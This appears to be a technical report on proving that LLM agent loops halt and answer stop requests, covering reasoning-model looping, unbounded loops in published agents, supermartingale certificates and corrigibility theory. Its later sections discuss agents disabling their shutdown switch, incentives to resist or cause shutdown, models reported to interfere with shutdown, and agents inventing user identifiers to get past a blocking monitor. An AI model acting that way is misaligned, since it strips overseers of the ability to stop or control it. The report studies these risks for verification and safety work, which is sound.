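All of these can exclude the end-of-text token. Du and colleagues give an example with two letters. The text starts with "a". After an "a", the model writes another "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2 and ends the text with probability 0.1. After a "b", it writes another "b" with probability 0.9 and ends the text with probability 0.1. Under ordinary sampling, the text has ten letters on average. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "a" forever. Nucleus sampling with a threshold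 of 0.85 never ends the text either, because it keeps only "a" and "b" after an "a", and only "b" after a "b". Top-2 sampling ends the text with probability 1, because ending the text is one of the only two options after a "b".

Welleck and colleagues proved that a tight network can generate text forever under any decoding method that always drops at least the least likely token. They constructed a tight network that always ranks the end-of-text token last, so such a method never picks it. They also found that the problem occurs in practice. When they gave GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and let it continue by greedy decoding, about 38% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens.

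Welleck and colleagues proposed always keeping the end-of-text token among the candidates. Its probability is then never lower than in the full model, so the bound ξ still holds. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which considers only one candidate, so they also changed the model to make the probability of ending rise with every token. All of GPT-2's continuations then ended within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21 to 27.

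The problem has returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The software divides a model's scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. At low temperature, 76% of the replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped, compared with 37% for a related 32-billion-parameter model.

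Part of the cause is imperfect learning. One small model looped in 30% of its replies, although the larger model that had generated its training examples looped in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise. Suppose that at one point the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If a model trained on them can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it every time. The small model also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13%). Loops also tend to persist because a model assigns a higher probability to further repetition the longer a text has been repeating.

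A higher temperature removes most of the looping, but the small models still write much longer replies than their teacher. The tightness theorem applies at any temperature above zero, because bounded scores stay bounded when divided by the temperature. But at a temperature of 0.5, the 30-point gap above becomes 60 points, and the chance of ending drops from 1 in 10^18 to about 1 in 10^31.

The simple solution for an agent is to limit the length of each reply, so that every model call halts regardless of the model or decoding method.

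### From one reply to the loop

The lower bound ξ also implies that even an uncapped agent loop halts with probability 1, provided the software draws from all the tokens, every tool call returns, and the harness uses the usual exit test, which ends the loop when a reply requests no tool. At the start of each reply, the end-of-text token has probability at least ξ, whatever the history contains, so each reply has at least that chance of being empty and ending the loop. The loop therefore makes at most 1/ξ model calls on average, or 10^18 with the figures above. If the harness rejects empty replies, a reply of one ordinary token can still end the loop, but the guaranteed probability of halting at each call drops to about ξ².

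So a proof that an agent loop is AST may be useless to the person paying to run the loop. In practice, a useful bound on the number of passes has to come from a limit in the harness. Hou and colleagues examined how often such limits are missing.

### Loops without limits in published agents

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which checks Python code for "infinite agentic loops" without running it. They define these as cycles in which an agent can keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to its history, without an effective limit. Many of these loops don't use the word "while". In LangGraph, for example, a programmer connects the steps of a workflow as nodes in a graph, so a loop may exist only as a connection from a later node to an earlier one.

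IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common list of facts: which code calls a model, which calls a tool, what grows from pass to pass, and which limits and exits exist. It has rules for eight agent frameworks. From these facts it builds a graph of what can lead to what, then finds every possible loop, meaning a group of nodes in which each node can reach all the others. It keeps the loops that an agent can enter and that contain something costly or growing.

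It then checks whether a limit covers the loop. It rejects exits that depend on the model's reply and limits that are in the wrong place. For example, if an evaluator sends an agent's work back until the work passes, a cap on the agent's turns bounds each attempt but not the number of attempts. Finally, a language model removes candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects from GitHub. Code analysis produced 340 candidates, which the language model cut to 74 findings. Two reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to see, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

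| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| A conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow whose steps form a cycle | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Restarts, delegation or feedback from an evaluator | 5 |

One of the retry loops is in a project called LiteRAG, whose planner calls a model for a plan until the program can parse the answer. The code discards parsing errors and calls the model again, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake would keep the loop going. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the harness responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again. It has no limit on these retries, and each one makes the history longer.

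Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed case, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues also had two language-model systems search the 264 projects with candidates, which found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan's results also vary between runs because its last step uses a language model. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases, so a clean report from IAL-Scan doesn't prove termination.

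The reviewers read the code to check whether anything in it forces the loop to end, so a confirmed case does not show that an agent has ever run forever. In this report's terms, they treated model replies and tool results as nondeterministic choices and assumed the worst scheduler. Many of the 68 loops may well end quickly in ordinary use, but a malformed document, a broken tool or an attacker could keep one of them running.

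### A turn limit is a ranking function

A limit on turns gives the simplest termination proof. The number of turns left is a ranking function because it falls by 1 on every pass, as in the capped loop from an earlier section.

Real agents often have loops inside loops, and each of them needs its own limit. Suppose an evaluator allows 10 rounds of work, the agent may take 50 turns per round, and the harness may call the model up to 3 times per turn if a call fails. The agent can make at most 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 calls. A ranking function for this program is

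V = 150a + 3b + c,

where a is the number of rounds after the present one, b is the number of turns after the present one in this round, and c is the number of calls left in this turn. It starts at 150 · 9 + 3 · 49 + 3 = 1,500. A failed call lowers c by 1. If the agent moves on to its next turn, c returns to 3 but b falls by 1, so V still falls by at least 1. The same is true when a new round resets b. Without the limit on failed calls, no such function exists, because a single turn could last forever. The limits on rounds and turns would then be useless, however low they were.

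The proof does not show whether the agent has finished its work. The subtask loop with p = 0.6 and ten open subtasks takes 50 passes on average. With a cap of 50 passes, every run halts, but about 36% of runs still have open subtasks. At p = 0.4, a cap of 200 passes also makes every run halt, but at most 1.7% of runs finish their list. Using V = n proves that the agent completes its work but requires an assumption about p, while using V = turns left proves only that the agent stops, with no assumption about the model.

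*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* has a theorem of the second kind. In its loop, one model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the first revises. The loop ends early if the critic approves, if the drafts stop changing in meaning, or if a quality score stops improving. The software measures change in meaning by turning each draft into a vector and computing the distance between successive vectors. The termination proof relies only on a limit on the number of rounds, which no setting can switch off.

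An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that every revision brings successive drafts closer together by a fixed factor, so the answer must converge. The author withdrew this claim because nobody has proved anything of the kind for a language model. In tests on 60 questions, the distance between successive drafts shrank on average, but it shrank in every round for only about 5% of the questions. Even a distance that shrinks in every round could level off above the stopping threshold, so it would not serve as a ranking function unless each round reduced it by at least a guaranteed minimum amount.

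The tests also show why relying on a model to end a loop is risky. When only the critic's approval could end the loop early, it used all six permitted rounds on average, and might have run much longer without that limit. Stopping when the drafts no longer changed took about four rounds and saved 38% of the tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. But stopping after the first draft saved 86%, and the answers were about as good. Picking the best of the six drafts could have raised the quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. The author concludes that deciding when to stop is easy and picking the best draft is the open problem.

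### Four stages and a fixed chance of success

Some researchers have tried to prove that a loop completes its task. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) consider a system in which a language model writes a program and a verifier checks it. The work has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the program correct with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with a fixed probability δ, and the system retries the stage after a failure.

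Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four stages take 4/δ. For δ = 0.5, that is eight attempts. The same result follows from the ranking supermartingale V = (stages left)/δ, which falls by δ · (1/δ) = 1 on average per attempt. This proof also works when the probability of success varies. If it is at least δ on every attempt, whatever has happened before, the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ.

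The mathematics is simple and correct, but Dantas and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for real systems. They report more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached the final stage in about the predicted number of attempts. In each trial, a program drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up, without running a language model or a verifier. The trials took 0.10 seconds in total. They confirm that the average of such sums is 4/δ, which Dantas and colleagues had already proved. The researchers list tests with real models as future work and acknowledge that δ may drift as a model's context fills up.

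A more basic problem is that tasks differ in difficulty. Dantas and colleagues cite published success rates as typical values of δ, including 54.3% for GPT-4 repairing security flaws in a single attempt. This figure is an average over many tasks, and the chance of success on any one task may be higher or lower. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible, for example because the specification contradicts itself, and that attempts at the others succeed 60% of the time. A benchmark with one attempt per task would show a success rate of 54%, and the formula would predict 4/0.54, or about 7.4 attempts. But a correct verifier never accepts a solution to an impossible task, so the uncapped loop halts with probability at most 0.9 and its expected running time is infinite.

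Applying the formula to the average δ also underestimates the number of attempts when δ varies among solvable tasks. If half of the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1, the average δ is 0.5 and the formula predicts eight attempts. The true average number of attempts is (4/0.9 + 4/0.1)/2, or about 22, because the difficult tasks take many more attempts.

A limit on attempts helps in both cases. In the example with impossible tasks, a cap of 30 attempts almost never interrupts a solvable task. With that cap, tasks take about nine attempts on average, and a third of all attempts go to impossible tasks. The harness could also stop earlier. If the impossible tasks fail at the first stage, a task that has failed five times in a row has a 92% chance of being impossible.

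The model also assumes that the system never has to return to an earlier stage. But if the solver finds a mistake, the language model may have to rewrite the code, which then has to compile again. In the worst case, every failure sends the work back to the first stage, so the system needs four successes in a row. For δ = 0.5, this takes an average of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 attempts instead of eight.

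Dantas and colleagues also give an incorrect formula for setting timeouts. They state that the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)^k, where α is a constant that is at most 8 when δ = 0.5. For k = 4, the bound is then at most 8/16. But four attempts are enough only if all of them succeed, which has probability 1/16, so the true probability of needing more is 15/16. The correct formula is the probability of at most three successes in k attempts. For large k, this is roughly (1 − δ)^k multiplied by a term that grows like k³, so no constant α makes the bound hold for every k. At 20 attempts, the true probability is about 0.13%, nearly 170 times their bound.

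### Agents that start other agents

Many agents can hand work to sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. Even if every agent has a turn limit and halts, the total number of agents may grow without end. Such a system is called a branching process. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) uses a standard result about these processes. If each agent starts R new agents on average, the expected total is 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1, but the process may continue forever when R is above 1.

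Suppose each agent starts 0.8 new agents on average. The first agent then has 0.8 sub-agents on average, these have 0.64 between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

A ranking supermartingale gives the same figure without summing over generations. Let V be the number of agents that have yet to run, and let each step run one of them to completion. Each step removes one agent and adds an average of 0.8, so V falls by 0.2 on average. Since V starts at 1, the expected number of steps is at most 1/0.2 = 5. This bound requires only that, whatever has happened so far, the next agent starts at most 0.8 new ones on average, so generations can behave differently and agents can depend on one another.

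The subtask loop is also a branching process, since closing a subtask leaves no successors and adding one leaves two. At p = 0.6, each subtask leaves 0.8 successors on average, as in the rewriting version of the loop, so a list that starts with one subtask takes five passes on average.

The expected total rises steeply as R approaches 1. It is ten agents when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is exactly 1, the expected total is infinite, but the process still ends with probability 1 unless every agent always starts exactly one other, in which case it never ends.

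If the average is above 1, the chance of never ending depends on more than the average. Suppose each agent starts two sub-agents with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, an average of 1.2. This process behaves like the subtask loop at p = 0.4 with one open subtask, so it runs forever with probability 1/3. If each agent instead starts twelve sub-agents with probability 0.1 and none otherwise, the average is still 1.2, but the process runs forever with probability only about 3%, because 90% of first agents start no others. A developer who tests this second system 20 times would have about an even chance of never seeing an endless run.

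The same arithmetic appears in linguistics. Du and colleagues mention that Zhiyi Chi used branching processes in 1999 to determine whether random grammars are tight. For example, a grammar that replaces each phrase with two phrases with probability 0.6, and with a single word otherwise, produces a finite sentence with probability 2/3.

A limit on depth guarantees that the process ends if each agent can start only a limited number of others, but the run may still be long. If each agent can start five sub-agents and there are three levels below the first agent, the total can reach 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a limit of 50 turns each, that is 7,800 turns. A single budget for the whole tree gives a much tighter bound. If the first agent receives 200 turns and its descendants' turns count against that total, the number of turns left is again a ranking function, whatever the agents do.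 This works only if new sub-agents draw on the existing budget, since a harness that gives each one a new budget has no limit on the total.

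## Returning control and answering a stop request, 2024 to 2026

Some agents, such as an assistant that watches a company's servers, should run until someone switches them off. Their owners need to know whether they keep returning control to a person and whether they halt when told to.

If the harness returns control to the user at the end of every turn, a proof that each turn halts also proves that control keeps returning. But GitHub's autopilot mode can restart the loop without waiting for the user, and a stop request can arrive halfway through a turn. Returning control and answering stop requests are requirements on an entire endless run, and proving them requires functions that can increase again after falling, for example when the user assigns new work.

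### Writing the requirements as formulas

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into program verification in 1977. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step", so GF means that something happens infinitely often. The requirements for an agent are then:

- GF user (control returns to the user infinitely often);
- G(stop → F halted) (a halt follows every stop request);
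- G(stop → F≤10 halted) (a halt follows every stop request within ten steps).

A person may restart the agent after a halt, so one run can contain many stop requests.

These are ω-regular properties, which means an automaton with finitely many states can check them by reading the endless run one step at a time. For the second formula, the automaton is a flag that goes up when someone requests a stop and down when the agent halts. One adds the flag to the program's state and checks how often it is up or down.

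Every ω-regular property reduces to one or more Streett pairs. A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often, so a run that keeps visiting A must also keep visiting B.

| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent halts for good | It is running | No states |
| Control keeps returning to the user | All states | The user has control |
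| A halt follows every stop request | The flag is up | The flag is down |
| The halt comes within ten steps | The agent has missed a deadline, now or earlier | No states |

In the third row, an unanswered request leaves the flag up forever. The run then visits A infinitely often and B only finitely often, which violates the pair.

### When the function may rise again

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all ω-regular properties. A Streett supermartingale for (A, B) is a non-negative function V of the state, together with fixed numbers ε > 0 and M > 0. Its average change in one step must meet these conditions:

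- from a state in A but not in B, V falls by at least ε;
- from a state in B, V rises by at most M;
- from any other state, V does not rise.

If such a V exists, runs satisfy the pair with probability 1. A property with several pairs needs one function for each.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy derive this result from a convergence theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. One can also prove the result by adding up average changes, as with ranking supermartingales.

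1. Choose a whole number m and follow the run until it enters B for the (m + 1)th time, or forever if it never does. In that period it takes at most m steps from B, which raise V by at most mM in total on average.
2. Each step from A outside B lowers V by at least ε on average, and V can't go below zero. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most (V(start) + mM)/ε.
3. This number is finite, so with probability 1 the run takes only finitely many such steps in the period. If a run visits B at most m times, the period is the whole run, so the run visits A only finitely often.
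4. This is true for every m. With probability 1, a run that visits B finitely often therefore also visits A finitely often.

If B is empty, the conditions are those of a ranking supermartingale, and step 2 with m = 0 gives the familiar bound V(start)/ε.

Suppose a user assigns up to ten subtasks at a time, and the agent works through them as in the subtask loop with p = 0.6, returning control when none are left. V = 5n falls by 1 on average at each working step. It rises by at most 50 when the user assigns new work, which is allowed because the user has control then. Control therefore returns infinitely often with probability 1, although V never converges.

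As with termination, a proof usually includes an invariant, and some pairs require one. In the last row of the table, a missed deadline puts the run in A forever, so V would have to fall forever, which no non-negative function can do. The invariant must therefore show that no run misses a deadline.

Streett pairs also cover requirements that at least one of two conditions holds. In Abate and colleagues' 2024 paper, a process starts at 0 and then, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive numbers or runs through the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the number is even infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so a method that has to prove one of them with probability 1 cannot work. But setting V = 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones, with the non-negative numbers as A and the even numbers as B, proves that at least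 one condition holds with probability 1.

The search for V uses templates and Farkas' lemma, as in termination proofs. The 2024 software can find V, an invariant and a controller's settings in one search. It solved 11 problems, each in under 30 seconds. One was to set a heater so that the room never exceeds 310 kelvin and, if the room is cold infinitely often, it is also hot infinitely often. The search took 28.6 seconds, or 4.6 seconds when a separate rule already enforced the temperature limit.

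### A stop request during a tool call

Suppose that after a stop request the harness lets the current tool call finish and then halts. The call ends with probability 0.25 at each step. Let V be 4 while the flag is up and 0 while it is down.

While a request is pending, V drops from 4 to 0 with probability 0.25 at each step and otherwise stays the same, so it falls by 0.25 × 4 = 1 per step on average. When someone presses the button, V jumps from 0 to 4. This jump is allowed, with M = 4, because the flag was down just before and the run was therefore in B. The argument holds whenever the person presses the button, so the proof can treat the timing as a nondeterministic choice. A halt therefore follows every stop request with probability 1. Since V is 4 at the request and falls by 1 per step on average, the expected delay is at most 4 steps.

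The proof extends easily to an agent that also writes a closing message, which ends with probability 0.5 at each step. V can be 6 during the tool call and 2 during the message, so the expected delay is at most 6 steps.

Without the closing message, the tool call outlasts a deadline of ten steps with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. The agent has only about a 0.3% chance of meeting the deadline on all of 100 separate requests. If requests keep arriving forever, the agent eventually misses a deadline with probability 1, so the formula with a deadline holds with probability 0, while the formula without one still holds with probability 1.

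The harness can fix this by killing any tool call still running ten steps after the request. The number of steps left before the kill is an ordinary ranking function, so every run meets the deadline, even if the tool call would otherwise have hung forever. The average delay also drops slightly, to 3.8 steps. All of this assumes the agent can't interfere with the button, the flag or the timer.

### Waits that keep getting longer

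The fixed limit M is a real restriction. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) shows this with a simple program. In terms of an agent, the user assigns one subtask in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the agent closes exactly one per step. The program involves no randomness, and control returns after every round.

Yet it has no Streett supermartingale. Let v_k be the value of V when the user is about to assign k subtasks. V may rise by at most M at that step and must then fall by at least ε at each of k working steps, so

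v_{k+1} ≤ v_k + M − kε.

Once k exceeds M/ε, V falls by a growing amount from the start of each round to the start of the next, so it must eventually go below zero.

Kura and Unno drop the limit. In a generalized Streett supermartingale, V may take any finite value after a step from B. It must still fall by at least 1 on average after a step from a state in A but not in B, and it must not rise on average after a step from a state in neither set. V = n then works for the growing lists. The value of V in any state is an upper bound on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, which is how V = 4 bounds the delay after a stop request. Conversely, if that expected number is finite from every state, it is a suitable V.

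If the agent works at p = 0.5, control still returns with probability 1, but the expected time until it returns is infinite, so no generalized Streett supermartingale exists. For such cases, Kura and Unno replace the number V(s) with a probability distribution over how many visits to A remain. They prove that such certificates exist whenever a program without nondeterministic choices satisfies an ω-regular property with probability 1, but searching for them automatically is difficult.

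The most powerful type of certificate they could automate compares several functions in order of priority, as in *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales*. Their prototype found such certificates for programs that have no Streett supermartingale.

### A complete rule that uses ordinary numbers

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) found a complete rule whose functions have ordinary numbers as values. They illustrate the problem with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. While the gambler is in debt, the casino uses a less favorable coin, say one with a 40% chance of winning. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually fall into debt and stay there forever.

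Here A is the set of states in which the gambler is not in debt, and B is empty. A Streett supermartingale would prove that the expected number of steps in A is finite, but that number is infinite, as it is for the symmetric random walk. So neither a Streett supermartingale nor Kura and Unno's generalized version can exist.

The casino's property nevertheless follows from two simpler facts. Starting with any amount of money, the gambler eventually falls into debt with probability 1. From a debt of one dollar, the gambler gets back to zero with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and otherwise stays in debt forever. Each spell of debt therefore has a 1/3 chance of being the last, and the gambler goes through three spells on average.

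Abate and Ichtchenko prove that every ω-regular property of a Markov chain splits up in a similar way. A proof of the property has to show that runs reach certain regions with probability 1 and that they have a positive chance of staying safe from there. Showing that runs reach a region with probability 1 is a termination problem, so any complete rule for almost-sure termination gives a complete rule for ω-regular properties. With the termination rules now available, the result covers chains with countably many states. The new rule can prove that a property holds with probability 1 whenever it does, and can otherwise prove a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability.

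As with termination, completeness means only that suitable functions exist, not that an algorithm can always find them.

### Letting the function go negative

Automatic searches often fail because V has to be non-negative everywhere. In the loop

```
y := 0
while x >= 0:
    y := y + 1
    x := x - y
```

x falls on every pass and is non-negative whenever the loop continues, but the last pass can take it far below zero. The function max(x + 1, 0) would avoid negative values, but it isn't linear, so a linear template can't express it. Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 when a termination proof may use x itself, provided that both the program and the functions are linear. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, extend this to polynomial functions and to all ω-regular properties.

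As before, the danger is negative values that grow in magnitude as they become rarer. If a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, a linear V can't behave like this, but a polynomial one can. For example, if V = xy + z, with y = 4^t and z = −2^t, the probability that V is negative is 1/2^t, which approaches zero as t grows, but the negative values still lower the average by 1/2 for every t.

But the average of V itself is then 4^t/2 − 2^t, which grows without limit. A function that has to fall on average is unlikely to grow that large. Takisaka and colleagues prove that the same trade-off exists for every polynomial V and every random quantity with a limited range, and use this to show that their rule is sound. On 170 artificial polynomial programs, allowing negative values let their software verify 34 to 40 more programs, an increase of 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points.

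### Requirements that hold with high probability

Suppose a tool call can hang and the harness has no timer. At each step after a stop request, the call ends with probability 0.25 and hangs forever with probability 0.001. The probability that the request leads to a halt is then 0.25/0.251, or 99.6%.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, prove bounds of this kind by combining a Streett supermartingale with a stochastic invariant. Here the invariant contains every state in which the call hasn't hung, and a run leaves it with probability at most 0.4%. Within the invariant, V = 4 works as before.

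The 99.6% applies to one request. The chance that the agent halts after every one of 100 requests is about 67%, and it is zero if the requests never end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, a bound for each request is therefore more informative than a bound for the whole run.

The 2025 method covers every property whose truth doesn't change when one adds or removes a finite piece at the start of a run. G(stop → F halted) alone doesn't meet this condition, because the removed piece could contain an unanswered request. It meets the condition when the state includes the flag, because the flag still records that request.

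For any such property, the method can prove a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability. Choose a small δ > 0 and let the invariant be the set of states from which the property holds with probability greater than δ. A run that leaves this set has at most a δ chance of satisfying the property, so counting it as a failure lowers the bound by at most δ. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the chance of satisfying the property, given the history so far, approaches 1 in runs that satisfy it and 0 in all others. In a run that never leaves the set, this chance stays above δ, so with probability 1 the run satisfies the property.

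The example in the 2025 paper is equivalent to the subtask loop at p = 0.49, which halts with probability 67% from ten subtasks. Abate and colleagues use the set n < 50 to prove that this probability is at least 62%. If a program has finitely many states, some invariant gives the exact probability.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reduces every ω-regular property to visiting a single set of states infinitely often. The automaton used in this reduction may have to guess. For example, to check that a server eventually stays up forever, it must guess when the last outage has ended. A bad rule for guessing can only lower the bound on the probability that the property holds, so any bound the certificate proves is still correct. The paper's software can search for a controller and a certificate together,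 and it verified several random walks that earlier supermartingale methods could not handle.

### What existing agent tools check

Most verification tools for language model agents deal with a different kind of requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. But the survey defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and interprets formulas over finite sequences. On a finite sequence, GF user means only that the user has control at the last step.

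The survey's example formulas either forbid an action or require an immediate follow-up. One forbids access to data without authentication, and another requires each tool's output to be checked at the next step. Runtime monitors, which examine each action before the agent carries it out, can enforce such rules because a violation is visible at once. According to the survey, these monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. They can't enforce G(stop → F halted), because a violation of it never becomes visible. If the rule had a deadline, a monitor could kill the process when time ran out.

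Blocking unsafe actions can prevent an agent from making progress. In one study that the survey covers, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented user identifiers and tried again, and some got stuck repeating failed attempts. The study tested only two models on one benchmark, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

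Two of the tools check rules about human involvement. AgentProof examines an agent's workflow graph, which must be fixed in advance, before the agent runs. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentVerify treats the language model as a source of nondeterministic choices in a finite-state machine and checks temporal formulas, including some about when a human must be involved. A tool like AgentVerify could in principle check GF user, but the check can succeed only if the harness forces control back to the user.

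ProbGuard is the only probabilistic tool in the 38 studies. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. It predicts bad events but doesn't prove that a good event will keep happening.

Someone also has to write the formulas. The survey reports that language models translate requirements into grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but the meaning is often wrong. In tests of one translation tool, 44% of the formulas were correct without human help and 86% when a person could clarify the requirement. Small errors matter a lot. For example, F(stop → halted) looks much like the stop-request formula, but it is true of any agent that goes a single step without receiving a stop request.

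## Shutdown when the agent can affect the switch, 2015 to 2026

The proofs about stop requests assume that the agent can't interfere with the button, the flag or the timer. But an agent that runs commands on a computer may have permission to end other programs, including the one that would halt it. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized goal-directed agents, therefore ask whether an agent pursuing a goal would leave a halt instruction working, assuming it works to begin with.

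### Five criteria for a shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study one simple correction, shutdown by a button, and list five criteria for the agent's goal.

| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button | Reaching a halted state |
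| 2. It has no incentive to prevent a press | Incentives |
| 3. It has no incentive to cause a press | Incentives |
| 4. It creates other agents only if they obey the button too | Both |
| 5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal | Usefulness |

The first criterion is the stop-request property from the previous section. Termination analysis can also handle part of the fourth criterion, if the state includes every program the agent has started. But it doesn't model incentives, and an agent can halt after trying hard to avoid halting. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines shutdown as a state that the agent eventually reaches, and acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down.

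The second and third criteria are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and c for shutting down after someone presses the button, and the button is pressed half the time. Its average score is 5 + c/2. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it scores 9, which is higher than this average whenever c is below 8. If it can make sure that someone presses the button, it scores c, which is higher than the average whenever c is above 10. Only values of c between 8 and 10 avoid both incentives. As the penalty for disabling the button falls to zero, this range shrinks to the single value 10.

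Soares and colleagues examined a way to keep c at the right value automatically. After a press, the agent receives compensation that makes its expected score the same as if nobody had pressed the button, so it behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The compensation then gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the device, which violates the third criterion.

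The compensation also violates the fourth criterion. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button, because it plans as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all five criteria.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately give up the third criterion. They propose AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown, and argue that this proposal can overcome the obvious objection that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button.

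### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to remove the incentive to disable the switch by making the agent uncertain about its goal. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

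Suppose the robot believes its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average if the human knows which case applies and blocks the action when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

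The result depends on how often the human makes the wrong choice. If that probability is e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot bypasses the switch when e is above 0.3. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

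Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions theorems that predict resistance to shutdown, using a similar idea. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent with some regard for people's wishes has a reason to comply. The theorems need further assumptions to rule this out. Thorstad also describes tests in which some models interfered with shutdown, and another team's reply that unclear instructions explain the behavior.

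### The model as the worst-case scheduler

Termination analysis treats the model as a scheduler that may choose anything its actions allow and assumes the worst choice, so the analysis doesn't depend on the agent's goals. The capped loop from an earlier section halts for any model because the model can't change the loop's counter. A more capable model has no advantage, because the proof already covers the best possible strategy for staying on.

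The guaranteed probability of halting falls if the agent's actions can disable the switch. Suppose that at each step after a stop request, the agent halts with probability 0.25 and permanently disables the switch with probability 0.01, perhaps by accident. The probability h of halting satisfies h = 0.25 + 0.74h, so h = 0.25/0.26, or about 96%. If these probabilities vary, 96% is still a lower bound as long as, whatever has happened before, the chance of halting is at least 0.25 and the chance of disabling the switch is at most 0.01. But if the agent can disable the switch at will, the worst-case scheduler makes it do so at the first opportunity, and the guaranteed probability of halting is 0.

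The halt can also break before anyone needs it. If it has a 0.01 probability of breaking at each step, the probability that it still works after 100 steps of ordinary work is 0.99^100, or 37%, so a request made then leads to a halt only 35% of the time.

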